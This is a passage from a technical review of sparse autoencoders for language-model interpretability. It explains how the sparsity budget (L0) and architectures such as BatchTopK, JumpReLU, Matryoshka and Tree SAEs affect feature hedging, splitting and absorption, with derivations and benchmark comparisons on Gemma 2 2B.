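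Still, 200 is far above common practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most open SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, have a reported L0 below 100. These SAEs differ in width, model and layer, so their correct L0 may differ too. But if the result for Gemma and Llama is typical, many of the latents that researchers have studied are probably hedged.

### One threshold for every latent

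Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values from very low to well over 2,000. Both did badly at low L0. At high L0, JumpReLU was clearly better at sparse probing, and its c_dec rose much less.

One suspected problem with BatchTopK is that its single threshold can be too high for some latents and too low for others at the same time. Suppose one latent scores about 10 when its concept is present and up to 3 from interference when it is absent, while another scores between 1 and 2 when its concept is present and at most 0.5 otherwise. The first needs a threshold between 3 and 10, and the second needs one between 0.5 and 1. A shared threshold of 4 suits the first but keeps the second from ever activating. Raising the average L0 lowers the threshold, perhaps to 0.8, which suits the second but lets through interference on the first. JumpReLU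 can learn a suitable threshold for each latent.

Some evidence for this comes from projecting training activations onto each latent's decoder direction. If a latent mixes many concepts, typical activations should have sizeable positive and negative projections onto its direction, so the projections spread widely around zero. For BatchTopK, the spread was wide at an L0 of 10, narrow at 200 and wide again at 2,000. At 750, the central spread was even narrower than at 200, but there was also a separate hump of large positive projections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed, but they did not check individual latents.

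The learned offsets varied much more between latents in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs, as one would expect if the offsets compensate for BatchTopK's lack of separate thresholds. But the two kinds of SAE also had different training losses. In this version of JumpReLU, training can adjust the encoder and the thresholds together, whereas BatchTopK's threshold receives no direct training signal. Adding separate thresholds to BatchTopK without otherwise changing its training would show how much of JumpReLU's advantage comes from the thresholds.

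### Does the correct L0 recover the concepts?

The claim held in the small experiments, but larger tests with known concepts don't support it in general. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. About two thirds of the concepts form trees in which a specific concept appears only when a more general one does. The benchmark's SAEs have 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than there are concepts, and their L0 varies from 15 to 45.

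No SAE came close to full recovery at any L0. The best F1 score was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations reached 0.974, so the activations contained much of the information that the SAEs missed. As L0 rose, latents missed fewer true cases but fired falsely more often. This supports the idea that L0 has a best value, though even that value leaves a good deal of error. The benchmark uses 25 as a good setting for most SAEs, which is below the true L0 of 34, as one would expect for a narrow dictionary. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal at L0s of 20 and 25, which doesn't conflict with the Gemma results, where the two differed clearly only at high L0.

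A narrow dictionary has to leave concepts out, so some of the error in *SynthSAEBench* is hedging that no choice of L0 could prevent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gave its SAEs enough latents in the experiment described earlier, which had 3,200 equally common directions. It also set L0 to the true value of 20, but BatchTopK still found almost none of the directions. In a second version, some concepts were thousands of times as common as others, which is closer to real text. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9% of the concepts and TopK recovered 43%, while all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the concepts they found were among the most common.

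This is strong evidence that a correct L0 is not sufficient, even with enough latents and no correlations to exploit. It also somewhat weakens the case for adaptive rules, because the fixed rule did best even though the number of concepts varied between samples. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions during training.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports even worse recovery, but the results are less informative about L0. Plascencia trained plain L1 SAEs on 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, varying the penalty, the width and the share of concepts that appear only alongside another. None of 200 SAEs recovered the full set, which required a separate latent for every concept at a cosine of at least 0.95. Neither did any of another 3,300 SAEs trained with a faster method over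 the whole range of settings. Doubling the training time at one of the best settings made almost no difference.

Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout, which is another reason not to rely on it. But the share of latents active in the main experiment's SAEs was 10 to 28 times the share of concepts actually present. In one setting, the average sample contained eight concepts but activated about 123 of 256 latents. Some of those activations may have been tiny, since any value above a hundred-millionth counted. A stronger penalty didn't reliably help, and the strongest increased the number of active latents. Plascencia's results are what one would expect from budgets that are far too large, and they leave open whether the same SAEs would have recovered the concepts with an L0 of eight.

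The tests also differ in how crowded the concepts are. By the rule from compressed sensing, recovering k concepts out of n takes on the order of k·ln(n/k) dimensions:

| Concepts (n) | Present on average (k) | k·ln(n/k) | Dimensions available | Recovery near the true L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 17 | 100 | all |
| 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 768 | partial, best F1 about 0.88 |
| 256 | 8 | 28 | 64 | not tested |
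| 3,200 | 20 | 102 | 100 | 7–9% with three rules, 43% with TopK |

The one clear success had six times as many dimensions as the rule requires, while the worst failure had barely enough. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered nearly all 3,200 directions when they were equally common. But a real model may be closer to the crowded case. If Gemma 2 2B represents a million concepts and 200 of them are present on a token, the rule requires about 1,700 dimensions, and the model has 2,304.

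## Why does a limited budget make latents split and absorb one another?

Hedging mixes concepts that tend to occur together. In some pairs, one concept implies the other. Every comma is a punctuation mark, and every "Canada" token starts with C. An SAE with a limited budget can use one fewer latent on these tokens by using the specific latent to represent both concepts. The general latent then stops firing on those tokens, and sometimes no general latent remains.

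### Splitting, absorption and composition

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace one general latent. A small dictionary might have a latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) points out that the larger dictionary then has no latent for "punctuation mark", although the punctuation direction is still part of each specific latent's direction.

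Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A researcher can easily find both and use them together to detect the letter.

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the words it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent for that name fired instead. Someone who looked only at the words that activated the general latent would still label it "female words".

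Composition merges concepts that don't imply each other. With three shapes and five colours, a dictionary of eight latents can describe any coloured shape with two active latents, such as "red" and "triangle". A dictionary of 15 latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent, such as "red triangle". *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that composed latents can reconstruct just as well at a lower L0. But composition needs a much wider dictionary. For a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, it takes 10,000 latents instead of 200.

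A composed latent isn't always clearly a mistake. The blog post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* describes SAEs trained on data in which one of two "colours" always appeared with one of two "shapes". The SAEs mostly learned the pairs. But in the first dataset, the colour and shape in a pair always had the same strength. Commenters objected that such data give no reason to treat individual colours and shapes as more basic than the pairs, and the post's author agreed. "Red triangle" is clearly the wrong unit only if the data also contain red without triangles, or at least red and triangles whose strengths vary separately.

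This doubt is weaker for absorption, because the general concept also appears without the specific one. For example, most words that start with S are not "short".

### One latent instead of two

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Among the tokens that start with S, a fraction q are "short" and have the activation vector p + c, while the rest have p alone.

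The correct dictionary has one latent for p and one for c. It uses one latent on most S tokens and two on "short". A merged dictionary has a latent for p and another for the sum p + c. It uses one latent on every S token, and both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly. The average number of active latents per S token is

correct dictionary: (1 − q)·1 + q·2 = 1 + q

merged dictionary: (1 − q)·1 + q·1 = 1

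If "short" makes up 2% of S tokens, merging saves only 0.02 latents per S token. But every other S word that has its own latent can be merged in the same way, and 20 such words would save 0.4. Absorption becomes complete splitting when specific latents cover all the S tokens. Then q is 1, the average falls from 2 to 1, and the general latent never fires, so its place in the dictionary is free for something else.

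The general latent must stay inactive on "short", and an ordinary encoder can arrange this. If the general latent's encoder direction is p − c and the specific latent's is c, their scores are

on p: (p − c)·p = 1 and c·p = 0

on p + c: (p − c)·(p + c) = 0 and c·(p + c) = 1

The general latent's decoder direction is still exactly p, so a researcher who checks only that direction would find a perfect "starts with S" latent and miss the gap, which is in the encoder.

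Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the scores, rewards every step towards this arrangement. They describe the degree of absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1. The general latent has encoder direction p − δc, and the specific latent has decoder direction c + δp. On "short", the general latent's score is 1 − δ and the specific latent's is 1, which gives the reconstruction

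(1 − δ)·p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the scores sum to 2 − δ, so training can lower the penalty by raising δ, all the way to 1.

In the proof, the specific latent's direction grows longer as δ rises, which makes the reward for absorption look larger than it usually is. Most SAEs keep directions at length 1, so the specific latent's score has to rise to √(1 + δ²) instead, and full absorption lowers the sum from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1. The sum still falls as δ rises, so the conclusion holds.

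Chanin and colleagues found the predicted pattern in small experiments. They trained an L1-penalised SAE with four latents on four concepts in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. When the second concept could occur only with the first, the first latent stopped firing wherever the second concept was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two concepts' directions. The latents for the other two concepts stayed correct.

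Absorption can also be partial. A merged latent fixes the ratio between its two concepts, which is a problem if their strengths vary. When Chanin and colleagues let the general concept's strength vary, the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both concepts were present at full strength, which apparently corrected the ratio. When the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75, the general latent didn't fire at all. Absorption can also happen when the specific concept sometimes occurs without the general one. When this happened 5% of the time, the general latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

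Training may be unable to undo absorption once it has occurred. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that if a general concept is present exactly when one of its specific concepts is, absorption patterns can be partial minima of the training loss. At a partial minimum, no change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone lowers the loss. The paper's example is an SAE with one latent for Border Collies and another for the three remaining dog breeds.

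### A limit and a price reward merging differently

The proof covers only the L1 penalty. The calculations below extend the same example to the newer selection rules and don't come from a published paper.

With TopK and k = 1, the correct dictionary can use only one of its two latents on "short", which leaves a squared error of 1. The merged dictionary has no error, so training favors it. With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct "short" perfectly, and using fewer than k latents doesn't lower the loss, so training favors neither.

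That changes when the token involves another concept. If "short" also involves the concept "adjective", the correct dictionary needs three latents, so k = 2 is too few again, while the merged dictionary needs only two. In general, TopK favors merging whenever the freed latent could represent something about the token that is still unexplained. This is probably true of almost every token in a language model, since SAEs at typical budgets leave a noticeable part of the activation vector unexplained.

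BatchTopK can reward merging even when the token itself has nothing left to reconstruct. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 tokens that start with S and q is 0.2. The correct dictionary uses 1,200 activations on them and the merged one uses 1,000. BatchTopK gives the other 200 activations to whichever tokens in the batch have the highest remaining scores, which reduces the total error.

The BatchTopK experiment by Chanin and colleagues fits this account. Their data had 12 concepts, including a general concept present in 40% of samples and a specific one present in 60% of those. The other ten were each present 15% of the time, so the average sample contained 2.14 concepts. With k = 2, the correct dictionary was slightly over budget. Merging the pair lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within budget, and the SAE did learn to merge them. A budget of 3 would have removed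 this incentive to merge, though we can't tell from the experiment whether the SAE would then have learned the correct latents.

With JumpReLU, merging reduces the sparsity penalty by λ on every "short" token, however few concepts the token contains. The penalty therefore always rewards merging, whereas a limit on the number of active latents does so only when it is tight. Lowering λ makes the reward smaller but can't remove it.

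Merging can also let the autoencoder represent concepts that are too faint to justify a latent of their own. If p and c both have strength 0.8 and λ is 1, a latent for either one alone would remove only 0.64 of squared error, less than the penalty of 1 for using it. A merged latent removes 1.28, which is more than the penalty.

Training won't necessarily find the merged dictionary just because its loss is lower. In the original JumpReLU method, the sparsity penalty adjusts only the thresholds, so it doesn't directly push the general latent's encoder away from "short". Even so, absorption occurs in JumpReLU SAEs trained on real language models.

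### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption with spelling because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. They then examined the activation vector at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They used these probes as a reference for what the activation vector contained.

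For each letter, they also picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe, in every Gemma Scope residual stream SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of these SAEs detected first letters as well as the probes did. At low L0, the latents rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many correct words, while at high L0 they missed fewer but fired falsely more often.

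F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Both ranges are well below the best L0 for sparse probing, about 200, which fits the earlier suggestion that a latent used alone as a detector needs a tighter budget. But Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 differed between letters. For rare letters such as "z", the lowest available L0 was best.

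In one layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S and had an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually did. It therefore contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

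Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used that contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much the model's score for the letter S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test with the probe's direction removed from latent 1085. So the absorbed direction was the part of the latent that supplied the first letter of "short" to the model.

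To count such cases, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were silent. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one latent had the largest effect on the model's answer, by a clear margin, and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

absorption rate = (cases of absorption) / (words the probe classifies correctly)

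The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0, as the derivation suggests. A wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, each of which can absorb a letter, and a lower L0 increases the benefit of activating one fewer latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1-penalised SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B and TopK SAEs for Llama.

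The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers the model has already copied the spelling information to the position where it gives its answer.

First letters may also be unusually easy to absorb. Thousands of tokens start with S, and a latent for any one of them can absorb the "starts with S" feature. A general concept with only a few specific versions has fewer latents that could absorb it, so the absorption rates for spelling may not hold for other concepts.

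### How SAEBench measures splitting and absorption

*SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes a modified version of this measure. To make the measure work at every layer and detect partial absorption, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) replaced the experiments on the model's answers with a calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction.

They first identify the main latents for each letter, using a rule from Chanin and colleagues. They measure the F1 score of a classifier that uses only the best latent, then add latents one at a time. If a new latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, it counts as a split and joins the main latents. For the two "L" latents, adding the second raised F1 by about 0.08.

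For each word, M is the total contribution of the main latents along the probe's direction, and A is the total contribution of the other latents that point the same way. The score is

absorption score = A / (A + M)

For "short", the main latent contributes nothing, so the score is 1. If the main latents contributed 6 and the others 2, the score would be 0.25. A word scores zero if the main latents account for everything the probe detects. The SAE's overall score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly.

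This measure has two weaknesses. The first is that its default settings count even very small contributions from latents as absorption. Suppose the main latents contribute a total of 6, and 20 unrelated latents contribute 0.05 each because their directions overlap slightly with the probe's. The score could then be 1/7, or about 0.14, without any real absorption.

The line between splitting and absorption also depends on the 0.03 cutoff. A latent that covers 2% of a letter's words will rarely raise F1 by that much, so it counts as absorbing rather than as a small split. If a letter divided neatly into 50 such latents, *SAEBench* would measure severe absorption. That result may be right for someone who wants to detect the letter with a few latents, but it doesn't show that any general latent has unexpected gaps.

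Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Absorption decreased as L0 rose. Small accidental overlaps can't explain this trend, because their total should grow as more latents are active. Absorption also increased with width, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. All the SAEs trained on the same amount of data, so the wider ones may also have been less fully trained.

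Nobody seems to have measured how noisy these scores are. In a 2026 audit of *SAEBench*, Chanin found several other metrics too noisy to separate similar SAEs, but did not test the absorption score because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality.

### A different event with the same name

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to predict in *HiPACE* when absorption will occur, but they use the word to mean nearly the opposite of its usual sense. Usually, absorption means that "apple" keeps its latent and the "fruit" latent stops firing on apples, so a researcher can't use the "fruit" latent to detect every fruit. In *HiPACE*, it means that the "fruit" latent survives and the latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear" disappear into it, so a researcher would lose the ability to tell fruits apart.

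Their model has a parent direction v and a family of child concepts with directions v + αrᵢ. Each rᵢ has length 1 and is at right angles to v and to the others, and α controls how much the children differ. If k children are active on a token, the activation vector is

x = k·v + α·(r₁ + … + rₖ)

An SAE with one latent per child uses k latents and reconstructs x perfectly, at a cost of λk. An SAE with only the parent latent uses one latent but loses all the differences between the children, at a cost of λ + α²k. The two costs are equal when

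λ = α²k / (k − 1)

Above this boundary, it is cheaper to use only the parent latent. For three active children and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.375.

The child latents in this comparison already contain the parent direction. In the usual terminology, the family has split completely, and neither option is the correct dictionary, which would have separate latents for v and each rᵢ. Adding that dictionary to the comparison, again with three active children and α = 0.5, gives these costs:

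| Dictionary | Active latents | Squared error | Cost at λ = 0.1 | Cost at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Children that include the parent | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Parent and differences separately | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.00 |

The correct dictionary is never the sparsest, because it always uses one more latent than the split dictionary, for the same reason that it used one more on "short".

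The boundary applies only when at least two children are active at once. With one active child, a latent for "apple" uses as much of the budget as a latent for "fruit" and leaves no error, so the parent latent is never the better choice. Several children might be active in a list of fruits, but presumably mostly one is active for the word "apple" by itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α. The predicted and observed boundaries differed by at most 5.3%. But this test compared the two options on each sample without training an SAE, so it mainly confirms the algebra. When they trained TopK SAEs, the change occurred close to the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. The other four had families of 16 children, and there the SAEs kept the parent latent alongside latents for the differences.

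The prediction failed its first test on a real model. Zhang and colleagues took 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and estimated a boundary for each from the activations of Pythia-160M. They had to use the size of the family in place of the number of active children. Families with lower boundaries should collapse more easily, so a larger share of their members should have the same highest-scoring latent. They preregistered a prediction that the correlation between the boundary and this share would be −0.6 or below. It was +0.41, and a replication on Pythia-410M gave +0.49. They attribute much of this to family size, because in a small family any one latent can score highest for a large share of the members by chance.

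They then developed a new measure that compares how well the SAE's directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its individual children. Once they had settled on the method, they applied it to families they had not used before. The correlations, adjusted for family size, were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Random groups of words did not produce correlations this strong.

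The new result is evidence that dictionaries reflect families of related words, but only weak evidence for the boundary. With family size held constant, the estimated boundary depends only on how much the children differ. The correlation therefore mostly means that an SAE represents the shared direction relatively well when the members of a family are similar, which one would expect without the theory. The SAEs used TopK, which has no sparsity penalty λ to compare with the boundary, so the test could rank families by how easily they should collapse but couldn't check whether any collapsed at the predicted point.

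## Do adaptive budgets or hierarchical dictionaries reduce absorption?

Absorption lets an SAE use one fewer active latent on each token where it occurs. An adaptive budget only changes which tokens get the freed latents, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent absorption. Hierarchical dictionaries discourage absorption, usually by increasing the training loss when a general latent is inactive on a token that contains its concept. The best-known of them, the Matryoshka SAE, cuts absorption on Gemma 2 2B by more than half at all but the largest budget tested, while adaptive selection rules alone have smaller and less consistent effects.

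### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka SAE in the 2025 paper that also contains the "Lily" example. It takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation vector several times, using a larger part of its dictionary each time. In the main version for Gemma 2 2B, the first reconstruction can use only the first 2,048 latents, the next three can use the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and the last can use all 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the five errors, along with the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents:

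loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + ‖x − x̂₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest part of the dictionary and x̂₅ is the reconstruction from the whole dictionary. A latent in the first group contributes to all five reconstructions, while a latent in the last group contributes only to x̂₅. The first group has too few latents to cover every specific concept, so it lowers the error most by representing concepts that are useful on many tokens, such as "noun" rather than "Canada".

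The word "short" from the previous section shows why this discourages absorption. Its activation vector is p + c, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for the word itself. Suppose the general latent is in the first group and the specific one is in the last. If the general latent represents p and the specific one represents c, the first four reconstructions contain only p, so each has a squared error of 1. The fifth is perfect, so the total is 4. If the specific latent absorbs p and the general latent doesn't fire, the first four reconstructions contain nothing and the total rises to 8. Absorption still frees one active latent for use elsewhere, but it lowers the loss only if that latent removes more than 4 from the summed error there. In an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, any reduction in error elsewhere would be enough.

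So nesting weakens the incentive to absorb only if the two latents are in different groups, and even then some incentive remains. If both are in the first group, all five reconstructions are perfect with or without absorption. This fits Bussmann and colleagues' finding that absorption was worse with three groups than with five. With ten groups, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but the model's predictions degraded more and the latents were harder to interpret.

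On Gemma, the Matryoshka SAE selects its latents by applying BatchTopK once to the whole dictionary. Each smaller reconstruction uses the selected latents that belong to its part of the dictionary. The researcher sets only the average number of active latents per token, and training determines how they are divided among the parts. In one SAE with 36,864 latents and an average of 32 active, about 22 of the 32 came from the first 2,304 latents. A Matryoshka SAE therefore assumes that a fairly small set of general latents can roughly describe any token, and that more specific latents can refine the description.

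### From a toy tree to Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with 20 concepts arranged in a tree, where a child concept could be present only if its parent was. In an ordinary SAE, the latents for parent concepts switched off whenever a child was present. In the Matryoshka SAE they stayed on, and the learned directions closely matched the true ones. This version used an L1 penalty, which was adjusted during training to bring the average number of active latents towards the true average of 1.23 concepts per sample, a figure nobody would know for a language model.

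On the small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 1,000 latents had a "female words" latent that did not activate on "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average L0 had a latent for female words without such gaps, as well as separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". Absorption normally gets worse as dictionaries get wider, so this result is more impressive than the one on the toy tree.

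Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK spread each letter over three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance, 70% instead of 72%. Bussmann and colleagues expected some loss because merged latents are an efficient way to reduce error. At larger budgets, replacing Gemma's activations with the reconstructions harmed its predictions about equally with either method.

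The latents of Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating concepts. In one test, a classifier learned to recognise professions from biased data in which, for example, every nurse was female. Removing the latents for gender should then make the classifier rely on profession. This worked better with Matryoshka SAEs than with any of the six other kinds tested.

Matryoshka SAEs did not show this advantage on small models trained only on chess or Othello games, where board positions provide known concepts. They did about as well as other SAEs at an L0 of up to 150, and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model's activation vectors have only 512 entries, so 150 active latents is a lot for it.

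### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit SAEs change how the encoder works and leave the training loss alone. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, adapted a classical algorithm that selects latents in sequence. It starts with the whole activation vector as the remainder r, after subtracting the constant offset, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent i whose direction dᵢ has the largest dot product with r.
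2. Use that dot product as the latent's score.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution: new r = r − (dᵢ·r)dᵢ.

After each round, the remainder is orthogonal to the direction just used, so the next latent has to capture something else. The method assumes that a token carries a chain of concepts from general to specific, each orthogonal to those above it. Concepts at the same level, such as two breeds of dog, need not be orthogonal. Costa and colleagues call this *conditional orthogonality* and base it on work by Park and colleagues, who found such a geometry in language models.

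This also gives an adaptive budget. An extra round cannot increase the error, so a user can change the number of rounds after training, or keep adding rounds for each token until the error is small enough. This is harder with TopK SAEs, whose reconstructions on DINOv2, a vision model, could get worse when Costa and colleagues allowed more active latents than in training.

Costa and colleagues tested the method on a tree with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart, but its latents for sibling concepts acquired negative components of one another. Only matching pursuit recovered the correct relations both between and within levels, but it also failed when the siblings' directions overlapped too much.

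*Tree SAE*, however, compared several methods on a language model, GPT-2 Small, and found more absorption and splitting with matching pursuit than with plain TopK. A short calculation suggests why. If the dictionary contains a merged latent for "short", its direction is (p + c)/√2, and its dot product with p + c is 1.41. The correct latents, p for "starts with S" and c for "short", would each score only 1. Matching pursuit therefore picks the merged latent first, which leaves a remainder of zero, so the "starts with S" latent never activates. An ordinary encoder has to learn to keep that latent inactive on "short", but matching pursuit does so automatically.

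The toy tree may not show this because its samples contain so few concepts that a handful of rounds can cover them all, which leaves little benefit from merging. Costa and colleagues also found that, in vision models, matching pursuit learned dictionaries whose directions overlapped more than those of other SAEs, but the latents active on the same input overlapped less. This fits the same explanation, because a dictionary with separate latents for "starts with S" and for merged words would have latents that overlap but are rarely active together. Such a dictionary would also fit the results for matching pursuit on *SynthSAEBench*. Costa and colleagues present the method as a tool for studying a particular kind of structure, not as a superior SAE.

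### Giving each latent a parent

A Matryoshka SAE groups its latents but doesn't record which general latent goes with which specific one. Researchers usually find these pairs afterwards by checking whether the specific latent is active only when the general one is. *Tree SAE* calls this condition *activation coverage* and shows that it produces false matches. One latent in its experiments responded mainly to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". It met the condition as a parent of two other latents for time words, but also of one for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words too. Latents that are active on a large share of all tokens cause a similar problem, because almost any other latent is active only when they are.

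The paper therefore adds a *reconstruction condition*. It trains a linear probe to find the direction d* that best identifies the tokens where the child is active, and then computes

reconstruction score = the smaller of d*·d_child and d*·d_parent

The score is high only if both latents point towards the child's concept. For the political words, the "time" latent had a low score.

A Tree SAE has these relations built in. Every latent either has a parent at a more general level or stands on its own, and a child's score is set to zero unless its parent is active. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", merging them no longer reduces the number of active latents, since both have to be active anyway. The parent could still activate very weakly under this rule, so Tree SAEs also use a summed loss like the Matryoshka one, which pushes the parent to reconstruct reasonably well without its children.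 During training, the method regularly moves dead latents to parents with a large accumulated error.

On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 32 to 80, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had less than TopK. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than either. They contained many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions, which is partly to be expected, since they were designed around those conditions. The paper lists a high number of dead latents as a limitation.

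The budget in these Tree SAEs is even more rigid than in TopK. One version allows 21 active latents at the most general level and 5, 4 and 2 at the following levels, on every token. This assumes that "Canada" and a comma need the same number of concepts at each level of generality. Absorption still falls. The Matryoshka SAEs in this comparison also used TopK, so an adaptive budget evidently isn't needed to reduce absorption.

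A tree is probably too simple for language, however. "Canada" is a country and also starts with C, but a Tree SAE can give its latent only one parent. If that parent is the country latent, the parent rule doesn't protect the "starts with C" latent from absorption, and only the summed loss can. When Bussmann and colleagues traced how latents in small SAEs were related to those in larger ones, they found that many of the specific latents had more than one plausible parent.

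### One specific latent for each general one

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use a two-level dictionary in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. A TopK SAE first selects 32 general latents. Each general latent has its own small SAE, which has 16 or 64 specific latents, works in a space of four or eight dimensions, and contributes one latent to the reconstruction. In one example, a general latent for marriage had specific latents for "divorce" and "engagement".

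This design treats each general concept as a category that takes one value at a time. That suits "dog", since a dog normally has one breed, but it suits "person" less well, because the same person can be a woman, a doctor and Canadian. Only one of those details can be the value, so the others need general latents of their own. When no specific value applies, the small SAE still selects one, though Muchane and colleagues observed that the selected value then usually has a low score.

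They trained on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. Absorption was lower than in a TopK SAE and rose more slowly with width. The general latents also depended less on language. For sentences translated between English and French, they compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. On average, 8.4 out of a possible 16 latents appeared on only one list, compared with 9.8 for the TopK SAE.

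The hierarchical SAE also reconstructed activations much better, but the comparison somewhat favors it. It could use up to 64 latents on a token, 32 general and 32 specific, while the TopK SAE could use only 32. A larger budget usually reduces both reconstruction error and absorption, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra latents. A comparison with TopK at k = 64 would help separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the larger budget.

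### Four methods on the same model

The most useful comparison of adaptive and nested methods comes from Stępień and colleagues, who trained four kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 latents. SoftSAE is their own method, which predicts a budget for each token. They measured absorption with *SAEBench*:

| Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
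| 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.056 |
| 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.093 | 0.015 |
| 160 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.029 | 0.110 |

Letting the budget vary has no consistent effect on absorption. BatchTopK had more absorption than TopK at k = 20 and 320, less at 80, and about the same at 40 and 160. SoftSAE had less absorption than BatchTopK at every budget, and less than TopK at every budget except 20, where it used about two fewer latents than TopK. Its advantage over BatchTopK can't come from adaptivity alone, because both are adaptive. SoftSAE also explained less of the variance, so it may have given up some of the error reduction that absorption provides.

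The size of the budget affects absorption more than whether it is fixed or adaptive. As k rose from 20 to 160, absorption fell by about three quarters with TopK and by four fifths with BatchTopK. The derivation in the previous section predicts this, since only a tight limit on active latents favours merging.

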